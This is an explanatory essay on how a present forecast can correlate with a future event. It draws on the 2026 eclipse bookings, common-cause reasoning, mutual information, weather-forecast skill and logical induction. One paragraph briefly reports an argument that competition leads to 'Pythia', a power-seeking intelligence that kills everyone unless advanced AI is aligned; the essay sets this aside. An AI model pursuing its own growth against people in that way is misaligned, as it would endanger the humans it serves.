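# Prediction as correlated computation: how a present calculation can match a future event

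## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Predicting an event means working out, from present evidence, something that will match the event when it happens. For example, many years before the total solar eclipse of 12 August 2026, astronomers had precisely calculated its date, its track and how long the darkness would last, and many travellers spent money on trips based on their figures. That day the Moon's shadow crossed the North Atlantic, western and southern Iceland, and northern and eastern Spain from Galicia to the Balearic Islands. In the best spots in Spain, the Moon covered the whole Sun for a little under two minutes.

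Some of them did so very early. The president of the hoteliers' association in Sóller, on Mallorca, received his first booking for the eclipse more than three years ahead, from an American, and at first thought the dates were a mistake, according to *España vivirá un eclipse histórico en 2026* (2026), a report from the Spanish radio network COPE. Travel Extra's *Spain reports solar eclipse on August 12 2026 driving early hotel bookings* reported a surge in bookings a year ahead at hotels in Palencia, Cuenca and Teruel, some of which had stopped taking reservations to manage demand. By January 2026, there were no rooms left in Soria, Valladolid and Teruel, places that tourists usually pass over, according to *Tourism frenzy in rural Spain as 10 million solar eclipse seekers book* (Govan, 2026). *Hotel prices soar as visitors flock to Spain for total solar eclipse* (Mcmurtry, 2026) cites a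 newspaper analysis that put the average room in Soria at about €900 for the night of the eclipse, compared with just under €150 a week earlier.

Bookings also rose in the places where the eclipse would be total. Euronews' *Solar eclipse accommodation demand surges in Spain and Iceland* (2026) reported the rush for rooms on 31 July. Cotidianul's *Eclipsa totală de Soare de pe 12 august provoacă o explozie* (2026), a Romanian report based on it, gives figures from AirDNA, which tracks short-term rentals. Demand for 11 and 12 August was 7.4% higher than the year before inside the Spanish part of the track, with increases of 123% in Zaragoza and 109% in Logroño. It was 5.4% lower in the rest of the country, which included Madrid and Barcelona. Those cities lay just outside the track, where the Moon covered about 99% of the Sun, not enough to bring on sudden darkness. Almost two weeks before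 the eclipse, someone with a map of the surges could have sketched roughly where the shadow was going to fall.

It is odd that a calculation made the state of the world in July (who had reserved what, and where) match the state of the world in August.

### A claim about time

Agent foundations is a small research field that tries to describe mathematically what it is to hold beliefs, pursue goals and make choices. Researchers in the field call anything that does these things an agent, and some of them sum up what agents do as "agency is time travel". They argue that an agent models what would follow from each available action and picks one for its expected consequences. In that sense the consequence causes the action, even though the action comes first. On this view, an agent is a mechanism through which the future affects the past.

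Defenders of the claim define predicting as running an algorithm in the present whose outputs are correlated with those of the algorithm that generates the future outcome. They add that agents, to the extent that they model the future accurately, let information from possible futures flow through them into the present, and that this is how they can steer towards some futures and away from others. They rule out ordinary time travel and say explicitly that the accuracy comes from data about the past and computing done in the present. A more powerful model can use old evidence to predict reliably in less familiar circumstances, so on this account the flow is a matter of degree.

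The slogan is true only if people in 2023 had information *from* August 2026. Everyone agrees that they had information *about* August 2026, but that doesn't establish that the information came from then.

The defenders give the example of someone tempted by a second packet of crisps. He felt bad afterwards the last five times, so he expects to feel bad again and puts the packet out of reach. He acts on a regret he has not yet felt, and will never feel if the plan works. The eclipse is different because it will happen whatever anybody books.

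Some writers use the claim as part of a larger argument. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, they argue that competition rewards the agents that see furthest ahead and invest most in their own power. They think competition therefore tends towards an intelligence they call Pythia, a self-fulfilling prophecy that reaches back through time and values only its own growth. They expect Pythia to kill everyone unless people find a lasting way to make advanced AI pursue human ends. That conclusion needs several further premises about power and competition, which no account of prediction could supply, and the claim about prediction doesn't depend on them.

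### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the reasoning goes like this.

1. A calculation run now can be correlated with an outcome that still lies in the future.
2. It is correlated because the calculation and the process that will produce the outcome share something.
3. An agent acts on the result of the calculation.
4. So the future, in some sense, affects the present.

Hardly anyone denies that forecasts often match events (step 1) or that people act on them (step 3). People do disagree about what the calculation and the outcome share (step 2). They disagree most sharply about step 4, especially its first word, because someone can accept the first three steps and still not draw the conclusion. Some of the disagreement is real and some comes from using the key words loosely, and the only way to tell how much is to examine those words.

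### Calculations, outcomes and how well they match

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions for turning an input into an output, such as the steps of long division. In outline, the input for the eclipse forecast is the measured positions and speeds of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. The instructions are to calculate how the three bodies move under the law of gravity over one small interval after another. The output is the forecast, which gives a date and a track across the map. The outcome is what actually happens, here where and when the shadow falls.

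The defenders' definition of predicting also describes the outcome as generated by an algorithm. This is literally true in some cases, such as when someone does a sum on paper to find out what a pocket calculator is about to display. For an eclipse it is only a manner of speaking, because the Moon doesn't follow instructions or compute anything. It orbits the Earth, and physicists have equations that describe its motion. "Generating process" is a safer name for whatever produces the outcome, whether or not it computes anything, and step 1 requires only such a process.

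A process is deterministic if its state at one moment, together with the rule it follows, fixes its state at every later moment, so two runs from the same starting state end the same way. Long division is deterministic, and over a few decades the motions of the Earth and Moon are close enough to deterministic that the difference doesn't matter for everyday purposes. If a process involves chance, the same starting state can lead to several outcomes, and a forecaster can at best give each one a probability. Even a deterministic process can be hard to forecast, because the forecaster has to find out the starting state, know the rule, and finish the calculation before the event happens.

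The crowds at the eclipse were much harder to forecast than the shadow. In January, Govan reported that the Spanish government thought up to 10 million people might travel to rural Spain to see the eclipse. The day before it happened, Mcmurtry gave the government's figure as 446,700 additional tourists. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the later one covers only extra visitors to the track between 10 and 16 August, but they differ by a factor of more than twenty. The forecast for how long the darkness would last in Spain hardly changed in those months. Govan gave around 1 minute 45 seconds at most, and Mcmurtry gave less than two minutes.

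Some forecasts match their outcomes much better than others, and "correlated" covers matches of any strength. Two quantities are correlated, in the broad sense that the argument needs, if learning one changes what to expect of the other. (Statistics textbooks often reserve the word for the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together along a straight line.) A travel agent who knows only that a Spanish town lies on the eclipse's track should raise her estimate of how many of its rooms are taken. She may be wrong about the particular town, since a correlation can have exceptions. Mcmurtry mentions that prices in Valencia, which was on the track, had not changed in the week before the eclipse, while prices had risen in 21 of the 23 provincial capitals in the analysis.

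Correlation does need a range of cases, or at least of possibilities. A long run of correct eclipse forecasts is very good evidence that a forecaster knows something, but one correct forecast is poor evidence because it could be right by chance. This requirement makes step 1 slightly harder to justify than it looks. If the astronomers' calculation and the eclipse could each have come out only one way, it is not obvious what the range of cases is supposed to be.

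Mutual information puts a number on correlation and measures it in bits. The idea is to compare how often each pairing of forecast and outcome really occurs with how often it would occur if the two had nothing to do with each other. For a forecast P and an outcome O,

I(P; O) = Σ Pr(p, o) · log₂ [ Pr(p, o) / ( Pr(p) · Pr(o) ) ]

where Pr stands for probability and the sum runs over every pairing of a possible forecast p with a possible outcome o.

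Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days, and a forecaster announces rain on half of all days. If she decides by tossing a coin, each of the four pairings of forecast and weather comes up a quarter of the time, as expected when the two are unrelated. The fraction in the square brackets is then 1 for every pairing, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If she is right three days in four, the two correct pairings come up 3/8 of the time each and the two wrong ones 1/8 each, which gives about 0.19 bits. If she is right every day, the mutual information is 1 bit, the most anyone can learn about a question with two equally likely answers.

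It is also 1 bit if she is *wrong* every day, because anyone who knows her record can reverse her forecasts. The forecast only has to be reliably related to the outcome.

Swapping P and O in the formula doesn't change the result, so the forecast holds exactly as many bits about the weather as the weather does about the forecast. We can't tell from this number which came first, or whether either influenced the other. Someone who wants to say that information *flowed* from August 2026 to an earlier year must therefore get the direction from something other than mutual information, and the natural place to look is cause and effect.

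### What the two sides share

Two strangers, one from Ohio and one from Oslo, check in at the same hotel in Soria on the same evening. Both came because they had seen the same map of the eclipse, not because of each other. The map is a common cause, an earlier factor that influences two things and so makes them correlated, even though neither influences the other.

Step 2 applies the same idea to a forecast and its outcome. In the eclipse case, an obvious candidate for the earlier factor is the state of the Sun, Earth and Moon when astronomers measured it. That state shaped the forecast through the measurements, and it shaped the eclipse through gravity over the following years. On this picture, the forecast can match the eclipse without any contact with the future, because both result from the same earlier state.

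Defenders of the time-travel phrase also claim that the processes generating events at different times often share an abstract pattern, which the world works through when the event happens and the forecaster has already worked through on paper. They add that the pattern comes before both of its appearances, in an order other than that of time. A forecast may well depend on both common causes and shared structure. It remains an open question how much shared structure contributes to a forecast, and whether a forecaster needs to reproduce the process at all. Ancient astronomers forecast eclipses from a recurring interval, the Saros cycle, without a theory of gravity.

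### Acting on a forecast

In step 3, it is easy to confuse two kinds of forecast from the eclipse story. A traveller from Madrid has to know what will happen whatever she does. For instance, the eclipse will come at around half past eight in the evening, with the Sun only 7 or 8 degrees above the horizon, as an astrophysicist on the national eclipse commission told COPE. She also has to know what will follow from her own choices. If she books in Soria and finds a spot with no hill or building in the way, she will see the Sun completely covered. If she stays at home, a sliver of the Sun will remain visible and the day will not turn dark. She decides by comparing Soria with home, and the phrase "agency is time travel" is about comparisons of that kind.

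This matters for the definition of predicting. The forecast for the shadow can be correlated with an actual outcome, because the shadow does fall somewhere. But the man with the crisps forecasts regret, puts the packet away, and so prevents the regret he forecast. This must be why the claim refers to information from *possible* futures, and the matching in step 1 therefore has to cover what would have happened as well as what does. Forecasts often affect their own outcomes, as they do in most sensible precautions and when a forecast helps to bring about what it predicts.

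### What "affects" could mean

A standard way to tell causes from mere correlations is to make an intervention, which means changing one quantity from outside, overriding whatever normally sets it, to see what else changes. Suppose someone had altered every published map several years ago so that the track of the eclipse ran through Seville. People would have booked in Seville, but on 12 August they would have seen only a partial eclipse, because the shadow would still have passed over Soria. By this test, the forecast causes the bookings but not the eclipse.

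The other half of the test is to change the eclipse and see whether the bookings change. Suppose something had knocked the Moon off course on the night of 11 August. The shadow would have missed Soria and Sóller, but the American would still have made his reservation more than three years earlier. Changing the eclipse would not have changed the forecast or anything people had done because of it, so the eclipse did not cause the bookings either. The two are correlated though neither influences the other, as we would expect if they share a common cause.

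If step 4 is a claim about causes in this sense, it fails for the eclipse. Critics of the time-travel phrase say it fails in every case, because the only causes are an agent's present ideas about the future.

Step 4 is true, and nearly trivial, on a much weaker reading. If the eclipse had been due in September, the astronomers' figures would have been different and travellers would have booked for September. In that sense, what people did years in advance depended on what was going to happen. But a September eclipse would have required a different past. The Moon would have been somewhere else all along, the astronomers would have measured it there, and that earlier difference would have changed the bookings.

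For step 4 to be both true and interesting, "affects" needs a meaning between these two readings. It has to be stronger than the remark about September, but it can't require a reservation to change when somebody moves the Moon. The defenders look for this meaning in the shared structure of step 2. If one abstract pattern underlies both the forecast and the event, and comes before both, then perhaps the pattern affects the forecaster, and calling it "the future" is loose but excusable. How far this can work depends on what a forecast and an event have in common in ordinary cases, and on how much of that is a shared past.

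## Where the correlation between a forecast and a later event comes from

The idea that a forecast matches an event because they share a common cause is an instance of a general principle. The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach set out this principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* introduces the principle with two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals, but usually at almost exactly the same time. Anyone who watched them for long would suspect a shared source underground. The encyclopedia's newer entry of the same title (2020) states the general principle, which is roughly that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they become independent once we take that cause into account.

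Call the events A and B and the common cause C. The conditions, as the encyclopedia's supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* lists them, include these:

Pr(A and B) > Pr(A) · Pr(B)

Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) · Pr(B | C)

Pr(A and B | not C) = Pr(A | not C) · Pr(B | not C)

The upright bar means "given". C must also make each event more likely than it would be without C. Philosophers call the middle two conditions screening off. Suppose C is high pressure in an underground chamber that feeds both geysers. Someone who hears one geyser erupt should expect the other to erupt too, but if they already know the pressure, they learn nothing more about the second geyser from hearing the first.

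Now let A be a forecast of rain for tomorrow, and let B be rain tomorrow. Neither causes the other, so the principle requires a common cause. The obvious one is today's atmosphere, just as the earlier state of the Sun, Earth and Moon was the common cause in the eclipse example.

According to the supplement on common confusions, not every common cause screens off its effects. Low pressure over the Atlantic this morning is a common cause of the forecast and the rain, but the two are still correlated among mornings with low pressure, because both also depend on how deep the low is and which way it is moving. To remove the correlation, a description of today's atmosphere has to include everything that affects both the forecast and the rain.

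Reichenbach used his principle of the common cause both to explain coincidences and to describe an asymmetry between past and future. Anyone who applies it has already assumed that the common cause lies in the past, so they can't also use it as independent proof that nothing arrives from the future.

### Exceptions to the principle

According to the encyclopedia's older entry, the principle does not seem to hold in every case, and philosophers disagree about when it does. Two of the best-known difficulties involve bread and subatomic particles.

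The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the centuries. The two are correlated, though each may have risen for its own reasons. If a forecaster announced a slightly higher number every year, those forecasts would correlate with anything that rises over the same period. Seasons create a similar problem, because a forecaster who knows only that July is warmer than January will look skilful when scored over a whole year.

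Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements of their spin along the same direction always give opposite results. If they measure one particle this morning, they can forecast with certainty tonight's result for the other along the same direction. The reference article *Common Cause Principle* explains that no single common cause, such as matching instructions carried from the particles' source, can account for the correlations in different directions. Assuming such a cause implies Bell's inequality, which limits how strongly the results can be correlated if each measurement doesn't affect the other particle and the physicists' choice of direction is independent of the supposed cause. Experimenters have measured correlations beyond this limit.

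Neither exception undermines the common-cause explanation of ordinary weather forecasts. Meteorologists can remove the effect of the seasons before they calculate a score, and explaining why a storm arrived on the predicted day doesn't require entangled particles. The explanation is harder to apply to two calculations that agree because arithmetic allows only one answer, since it isn't clear that any event is their common cause.

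### A model with three bits

We can check this with a small numerical model. Let X be the present state of the world, reduced to a single bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A forecaster reads X with an instrument that errs 10% of the time and announces the reading as the forecast P. The outcome O equals X except in 10% of cases, when something intervenes and flips it. The instrument's errors and these flips are independent.

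P and O agree if neither is in error, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or if both are, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So they agree 82% of the time. The four pairings have these probabilities:

| | O = 0 | O = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P = 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| P = 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

If P and O were independent, every cell would hold 0.25.

A correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to +1. For two fair bits, it equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ, which for P and O is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The correlation between P and X is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the correlation between X and O is also 0.8. Multiplying these two gives the correlation between P and O, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each noisy step between forecast and outcome multiplies the correlation by another number below one.

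Putting the four cells into the formula for mutual information gives

I(P; O) = 0.82 · log₂(0.41 / 0.25) + 0.18 · log₂(0.09 / 0.25) ≈ 0.32 bits.

The present state X carries more information about the outcome O than the forecast does. X and O agree 90% of the time, so their mutual information I(X; O) is about 0.53 bits.

X also screens off P from O, as Reichenbach's principle requires. When X is 1, the forecast is 1 in 90% of cases, the outcome is 1 in 90% of cases, and both are 1 in 81%, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9. Someone who knows X and then hears the forecast has no reason to change her mind about the outcome. All of the correlation between P and O comes from X. (What would happen to O if somebody set P by hand is a separate matter, which these probabilities alone can't settle.)

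### Why a forecast can't beat its data

In the model the forecast holds 0.32 bits about the outcome, and the state it came from holds 0.53. Information theorists have a general rule about this, the data-processing inequality. If a forecaster computes P from data D, and nothing else connects P with O, then

I(P; O) ≤ I(D; O).

A forecast cannot contain more information about the outcome than the forecaster's data do, even if she adds random numbers of her own, uses a faster computer or finds a cleverer formula.

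The proof is short. Write I(P; O | X) for what P adds about O for someone who already knows X, and I(X; O | P) for what X adds for someone who already knows P. The information that X and P hold together about O is the same in whichever order we learn them, so

I(X; O) + I(P; O | X) = I(P; O) + I(X; O | P).

The second term on the left is zero because X screens off P from O. The second term on the right can't be negative, since on average extra information never reduces what we know. So I(X; O) is at least as large as I(P; O). Here I(X; O) is 0.53 bits, and the faulty instrument lost about 0.21 of them, leaving 0.32 bits in the forecast.

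Better measurement recovers some of the loss. If the forecaster takes three independent readings and uses the majority result, she misjudges X only 2.8% of the time. Her forecast then matches the outcome in about 88% of cases and carries about 0.46 bits of information about it. A perfect instrument would raise these figures to 90% and 0.53 bits. Better measurement could not raise them further, because the remaining errors come from whatever flips the outcome after she has looked.

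If she did better than 90% over thousands of trials, we could be fairly sure that she had another source of information besides X. The most likely explanation would be an ordinary one, such as that she had noticed an early sign of whatever does the flipping. Someone who thinks that forecasts literally draw on the future should expect results like this that have no ordinary explanation. The accuracy of ordinary forecasts is not evidence for this view as long as the data can account for that accuracy.

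However, the inequality does not account for the computation needed to turn data into a forecast. Someone with all the data she needs may still lack a usable answer until she has done that computation.

### How the match fades with time

Forecasts for tomorrow are usually better than forecasts for next week. To see why, imagine that x(t) is how far the sea off some coast is above or below its normal temperature on day t. Each day a fixed fraction a of the departure survives, with a between 0 and 1, and the weather adds a random disturbance:

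x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

The noise averages zero and has nothing to do with anything that happened earlier. Applying the rule twice gives a² · x(t) plus the disturbances of two days, and applying it k times gives

x(t+k) = a^k · x(t) + k days of accumulated noise.

Today's reading contains no information about future noise, so the forecast with the smallest average squared error leaves the noise out and is a^k · x(t).

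To find how well it correlates with the outcome, divide the covariance of the two (how much they vary together) by the product of their standard deviations (how much each varies on its own). Let σ be the standard deviation of x, and assume that it stays the same from day to day. The covariance is a^k · a^k · σ². The standard deviations are a^k · σ for the forecast and σ for the outcome. So

correlation = a^(2k) · σ² / (a^k · σ · σ) = a^k.

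The correlation shrinks by the same factor every day. If the noise follows the normal bell curve, a correlation of r corresponds to −½ · log₂(1 − r²) bits of mutual information. With a = 0.9, the figures are:

| Days ahead | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The best forecast also moves closer to normal as the forecast period gets longer. If the sea is 2 degrees warmer than normal today, the best forecast is 0.7 degrees above normal for ten days from now and about 0.2 for twenty days. Far enough ahead, it is just the average for the time of year. This happens because today's temperature is less correlated with temperatures further ahead, not because the future is any less definite.

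The forecasts so far have each been for a single day. In *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby defined predictive information as the mutual information between the entire past of a series and its entire future. For the sea temperatures with a = 0.9, it is about 1.2 bits, however many years of readings we have, because earlier readings add no information about the future once we know today's.

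In other cases a longer record keeps helping. If a coin has an unknown bias, each toss gives a little information about the bias and so about all later tosses. Bialek and colleagues showed that in problems like this, predictive information grows with the logarithm of the length of the record. For the coin, doubling a long record adds only about half a bit, so most of what a long record contains is of no use for forecasting.

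Under this definition, the forecaster need not be a person or a computer. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, cite earlier work that treats bacteria as prediction engines and measures the information that a bacterium's present phenotype (its observable traits) shares with the future states of its surroundings. A bacterium can prepare for future conditions if something it has sensed or stored is correlated with them.

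### Chaos and the cost of a longer forecast

Noise isn't the only thing that wears a forecast out. In a chaotic system the rule can be exactly deterministic, with no noise at all, and forecasts still fail because small errors in the starting state grow. At first they typically grow exponentially, by a factor of e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the system's average rate of error growth. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, and so its horizon is

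T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerated error / initial error).

Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperature to within half a degree and can tolerate an error of 4 degrees. If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. The tolerated error is 8 times the initial one, so the error reaches it after three doublings, and the horizon is 6 days. Halving the initial error extends the horizon by 2 days, and reducing the error a thousandfold extends it by only about 20.

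In the three-bit model, chaos degrades a forecast because the forecaster doesn't know the present state, X, exactly. X completely determines the outcome, O, but she has only a reading of X with limited precision, and she loses one bit of that precision each time the error doubles.

This is one reason why an eclipse is much easier to forecast than the weather. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but in 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the inner solar system take about five million years to grow by a factor of e. The American who booked his room in Sóller three years early could rely on the Moon's shadow arriving. Nobody could have told him whether clouds would cover the Sun, only how often the sky over Mallorca is clear on an August evening.

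The formula assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate, which may not be true in the atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the error extended it by two days, the next by one day, and the next by half a day, then all improvements together would never add more than four days. On this view, no measurement short of a perfect one could extend forecasts past a certain limit, which meteorologists have usually put at about two weeks for day-to-day weather.

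### What the scores show

Weather services have kept score for decades, so here the decay of correlation is a matter of record. A standard measure is the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is the difference between a value and what is normal for the place and time of year. At each point on the map, meteorologists take the forecast anomaly f and the anomaly o that the later analysis of the actual weather gives. In its simplest form the score is

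Σ f·o / √( Σ f² · Σ o² ),

where the sums run over the points on the map. Subtracting the normal values deals with the problem of the seasons, and a forecaster who only knows that July is warm gets no credit for it.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reports in its guide for forecasters that the anomaly correlation of its main single forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9. Below that value, the centre considers the forecast positions of large weather systems to have no practical use.

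As ECMWF (2015) explains, a forecast with a score of 0.5 has errors as large as a forecast that always gives the climate average. If forecast and actual anomalies have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, the average squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). Always forecasting the climate average gives an average squared error of σ². The two are equal when r is 0.5. A forecast with that correlation still contains information about the weather, but anyone who takes its anomalies at face value does no better than someone who always forecasts the climate average.

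Forecasters can improve a forecast by running the calculation many times from slightly different starting states and averaging the results. According to ECMWF, the averaged forecast remains useful until around day 10. In its scores from July 2023 to June 2024 for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, several kilometres up, the average did as well on day 9 as a single forecast from the set of runs did on day 7.

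The sea-temperature model explains most of this. A single simulated run contains random disturbances unrelated to the ones that will really happen, which lowers its correlation with the outcome from a^k to a^(2k). Averaging many runs removes these disturbances and keeps what follows from the present. With a = 0.9, the correlation five days ahead is 0.35 for one run and 0.59 for the average of many. The gain in days is smaller for the real atmosphere, where forecasts stay good for several days and then get worse quickly.

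The limit also depends on what one tries to forecast, because some common causes last longer than others. The temperature of the tropical Pacific changes slowly and affects weather far away. In their annual review, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's seasonal forecasts gave a very good signal of the Pacific's change from warm El Niño to cool La Niña in 2024, though the predicted cooling was initially too fast. The temperature forecasts for the winter of 2024–25 were much less successful, which didn't surprise the reviewers because the Pacific had no strong influence that winter.

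In May 2024, the seasonal system forecast 23 tropical storms in the Atlantic, give or take 4, compared with about 13 in an average year. The season was busier than average, as forecast, but its 18 storms fell just below the predicted range. This partial match is about what one would expect when the common cause accounts for only part of the outcome.

### Machine-learned forecasts and the two-week limit

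Traditional weather models calculate the movement of the air from the laws of physics. Machine-learned models find patterns in decades of reconstructed past weather. ECMWF made its own model of this kind, the AIFS, fully operational in February 2025. Haiden and colleagues found that such models are as accurate at a given lead time as the centre's physics-based forecast is at a lead time about a third of a day shorter. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report a reduction of typically 5–15% in errors several days ahead.

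These two figures are fairly consistent. If errors double every two days, as in the worked example, a forecast with errors 10% smaller reaches a given error about 0.3 days later.

The machine-learned models at ECMWF start from the same estimate of the current weather as the physics-based forecast, so their advantage must come from the archive of past weather or from making better use of the information they have. The archive counts as part of the data, so both explanations are compatible with the data-processing inequality. Haiden and colleagues also found that the advantage tends to shrink over time unless ECMWF retrains the models on more recent weather.

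The AIFS can forecast the position of tropical cyclones about half a day further ahead than the physics-based model with the same accuracy, but it tends to underestimate their strength. None of these scores comes near the two-week limit.

Some researchers have used machine-learned models to study the limit itself. The title of *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) gives a figure more than twice the traditional limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) covers a reason for caution, and its subtitle is a question about whether these are features or bugs of accurate AI weather models. The butterfly stands for Lorenz's tiny errors, which grow until they change the weather everywhere. A model could score well for ten days and still let tiny errors grow too slowly. This would hardly show in daily forecasting, because the errors in the starting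 state are never tiny. But anyone who used such a model to estimate how far near-perfect measurements could extend a forecast would get too optimistic an answer.

It also matters where the starting state comes from. Researchers can pick a past date and adjust the starting state, within plausible bounds, until the model's run matches the weather that followed. A good match weeks ahead would suggest that the atmosphere holds more information about later weather than forecasters have managed to extract. But the run wouldn't be a forecast, because the researchers used the later weather to choose the starting state.

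## What "correlated" means when both calculations are deterministic

Suppose a computer will calculate the millionth decimal digit of pi and print it at noon tomorrow. A forecaster next door wants to predict the digit, so she runs her own pi program tonight and gets a 1. At noon tomorrow, the computer prints a 1.

Her forecast fits the defenders' definition of predicting better than an eclipse forecast does, because here an algorithm generates the outcome. But it is hard to say in what sense the forecast and the outcome are correlated, because correlation requires a range of cases. The millionth decimal of pi has always been 1, so neither calculation could have given any other answer unless a machine broke down.

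Because the forecast P and the outcome O are both certain to be 1, every probability in the formula for mutual information is 1. The fraction in the square brackets is 1 / (1 · 1) and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is 0 bits. The correlation coefficient is undefined because it divides by two standard deviations that are both zero. Both results would be the same if someone had written down a 1 without calculating anything.

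The chance that the machine will break down makes the outcome very slightly uncertain, but that doesn't explain how the forecast could be correlated with the printout. The forecaster learned nothing about tomorrow's breakdowns by computing pi, so something else has to vary if the two are correlated.

### Varying the input

The simplest remedy is to choose the digit at random. Someone draws a number N between 1 and 1,000,000 and sends it to both machines, each of which computes the Nth decimal of pi. Each digit from 0 to 9 makes up almost exactly a tenth of the first million decimals. The rarest, 6, appears 99,548 times, and the most common, 5, appears 100,359 times. The two outputs now vary with N and always agree, so their mutual information is about log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the forecaster's program computed only whether the digit was odd or even, the mutual information would be about 1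 bit.

When two programs f and g receive the same random input N, the correlation between the programs is the ordinary correlation between f(N) and g(N). The shared input is their common cause. N determines both outputs, so if we know N and can compute them, learning one gives us no further information about the other.

But the answer depends on which inputs we count. The fraction 355/113 is 3.1415929..., which agrees with pi to six decimal places. A program that divides 355 by 113 always predicts the pi machine correctly if N is between 1 and 6, but if N can be anything up to a million, the program is right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. The computer next door will print only one digit, so we can't learn from it which range to use.

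Both programmers received the same N as input, which explains why they answered the same question but not why they got the same answer. They may have used different methods, such as a formula with arctangents and one of Ramanujan's series.

### The beliefs of someone who has not done the sum

Before the forecaster ran her program, she didn't know the millionth decimal of pi. As far as she knew, it could have been any of ten digits, and these possibilities give us a range of cases without changing the question.

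*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates this kind of uncertainty from the more familiar kind, using the example of a computer running a known algorithm. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we might be unsure because we haven't worked out the result, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. We have to look at the coin to settle the first doubt, but we can settle the second, which the paper calls logical uncertainty, by thinking alone.

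Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a deterministic calculation. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In the logician's sense of "implies", any statement implies every true statement, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth of arithmetic. Someone who obeys the rules perfectly must therefore be as sure of the millionth decimal of pi as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

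If we set that rule aside for now, we can define logical correlation as dependence between the outputs of two calculations in the beliefs of someone who has run neither. Her beliefs can be laid out in a table with ten rows for the forecast and ten columns for the printout, one for each digit. If she knows that both programs compute the same digit, but not which one, she assigns a probability of 10% to each of the ten cells where they agree and 0 to the other ninety. For her, the forecast provides 3.32 bits of information about the printout. If she allows a 1% chance that one of the programs has a bug, and spreads it evenly over the ninety cells where they disagree, the forecast provides about 3.2 bits.

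Someone who sees two pieces of code and doesn't realise that both compute pi puts 1% in each of the hundred cells of the table and gets 0 bits. Someone who has already worked out the digit also gets 0 bits, because she has nothing left to learn. The correlation exists only for people who know how the calculations are related but haven't finished either.

### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a rule for such beliefs, similar to the rules for beliefs about coins. They imagine a market in which every sentence of a formal language has a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another.

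Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. She spends 50 cents a day until the proof appears. After that, every share she buys is worth a dollar, so her profits grow without limit although she never risks more than a fixed sum. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. They call a set of prices a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit it. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out the day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. They also give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor.

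It follows that if no efficient method can pick out the 7s in an endless list of pi's digits, all too far out to compute in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Now suppose two programs compute the same digits. Running both would always refute the sentence "the first program prints a 7 and the second prints an 8", and the market learns to price such sentences near zero long before anyone has run the programs. If the outputs were priced as unrelated, the price would be about 1 cent (10% of 10%). The prices therefore reflect the logical correlation, which the market has learned from easier cases.

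The probabilities of individual sentences don't show how strong such correlations can be. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if one particular distant digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't compute the digit should give each sentence a probability of 50%, even though a cluster of a billion sentences will turn out to be either all true or all false.

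Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run. For any list of sentences that the market learns to price well, its prices are good after some day, but that day may be extremely late. The market isn't guaranteed to give a sensible price for the millionth decimal of pi tonight, for example. The algorithm also wastes computing time and doesn't choose what to reason about next, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but impractical. It does show that probabilities for unfinished calculations can follow strict rules, which is enough to answer the objection that logical correlation makes no sense.

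A different objection is that beliefs seem to be the wrong basis for defining correlation. The two programs would print the same digit even if nobody had any beliefs about them. A definition based on beliefs doesn't explain why someone who expects them to agree is right.

### The length of the shortest program

Another approach does without both probabilities and beliefs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y. The algorithmic mutual information of the two strings is

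I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. The equation holds up to a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the strings.

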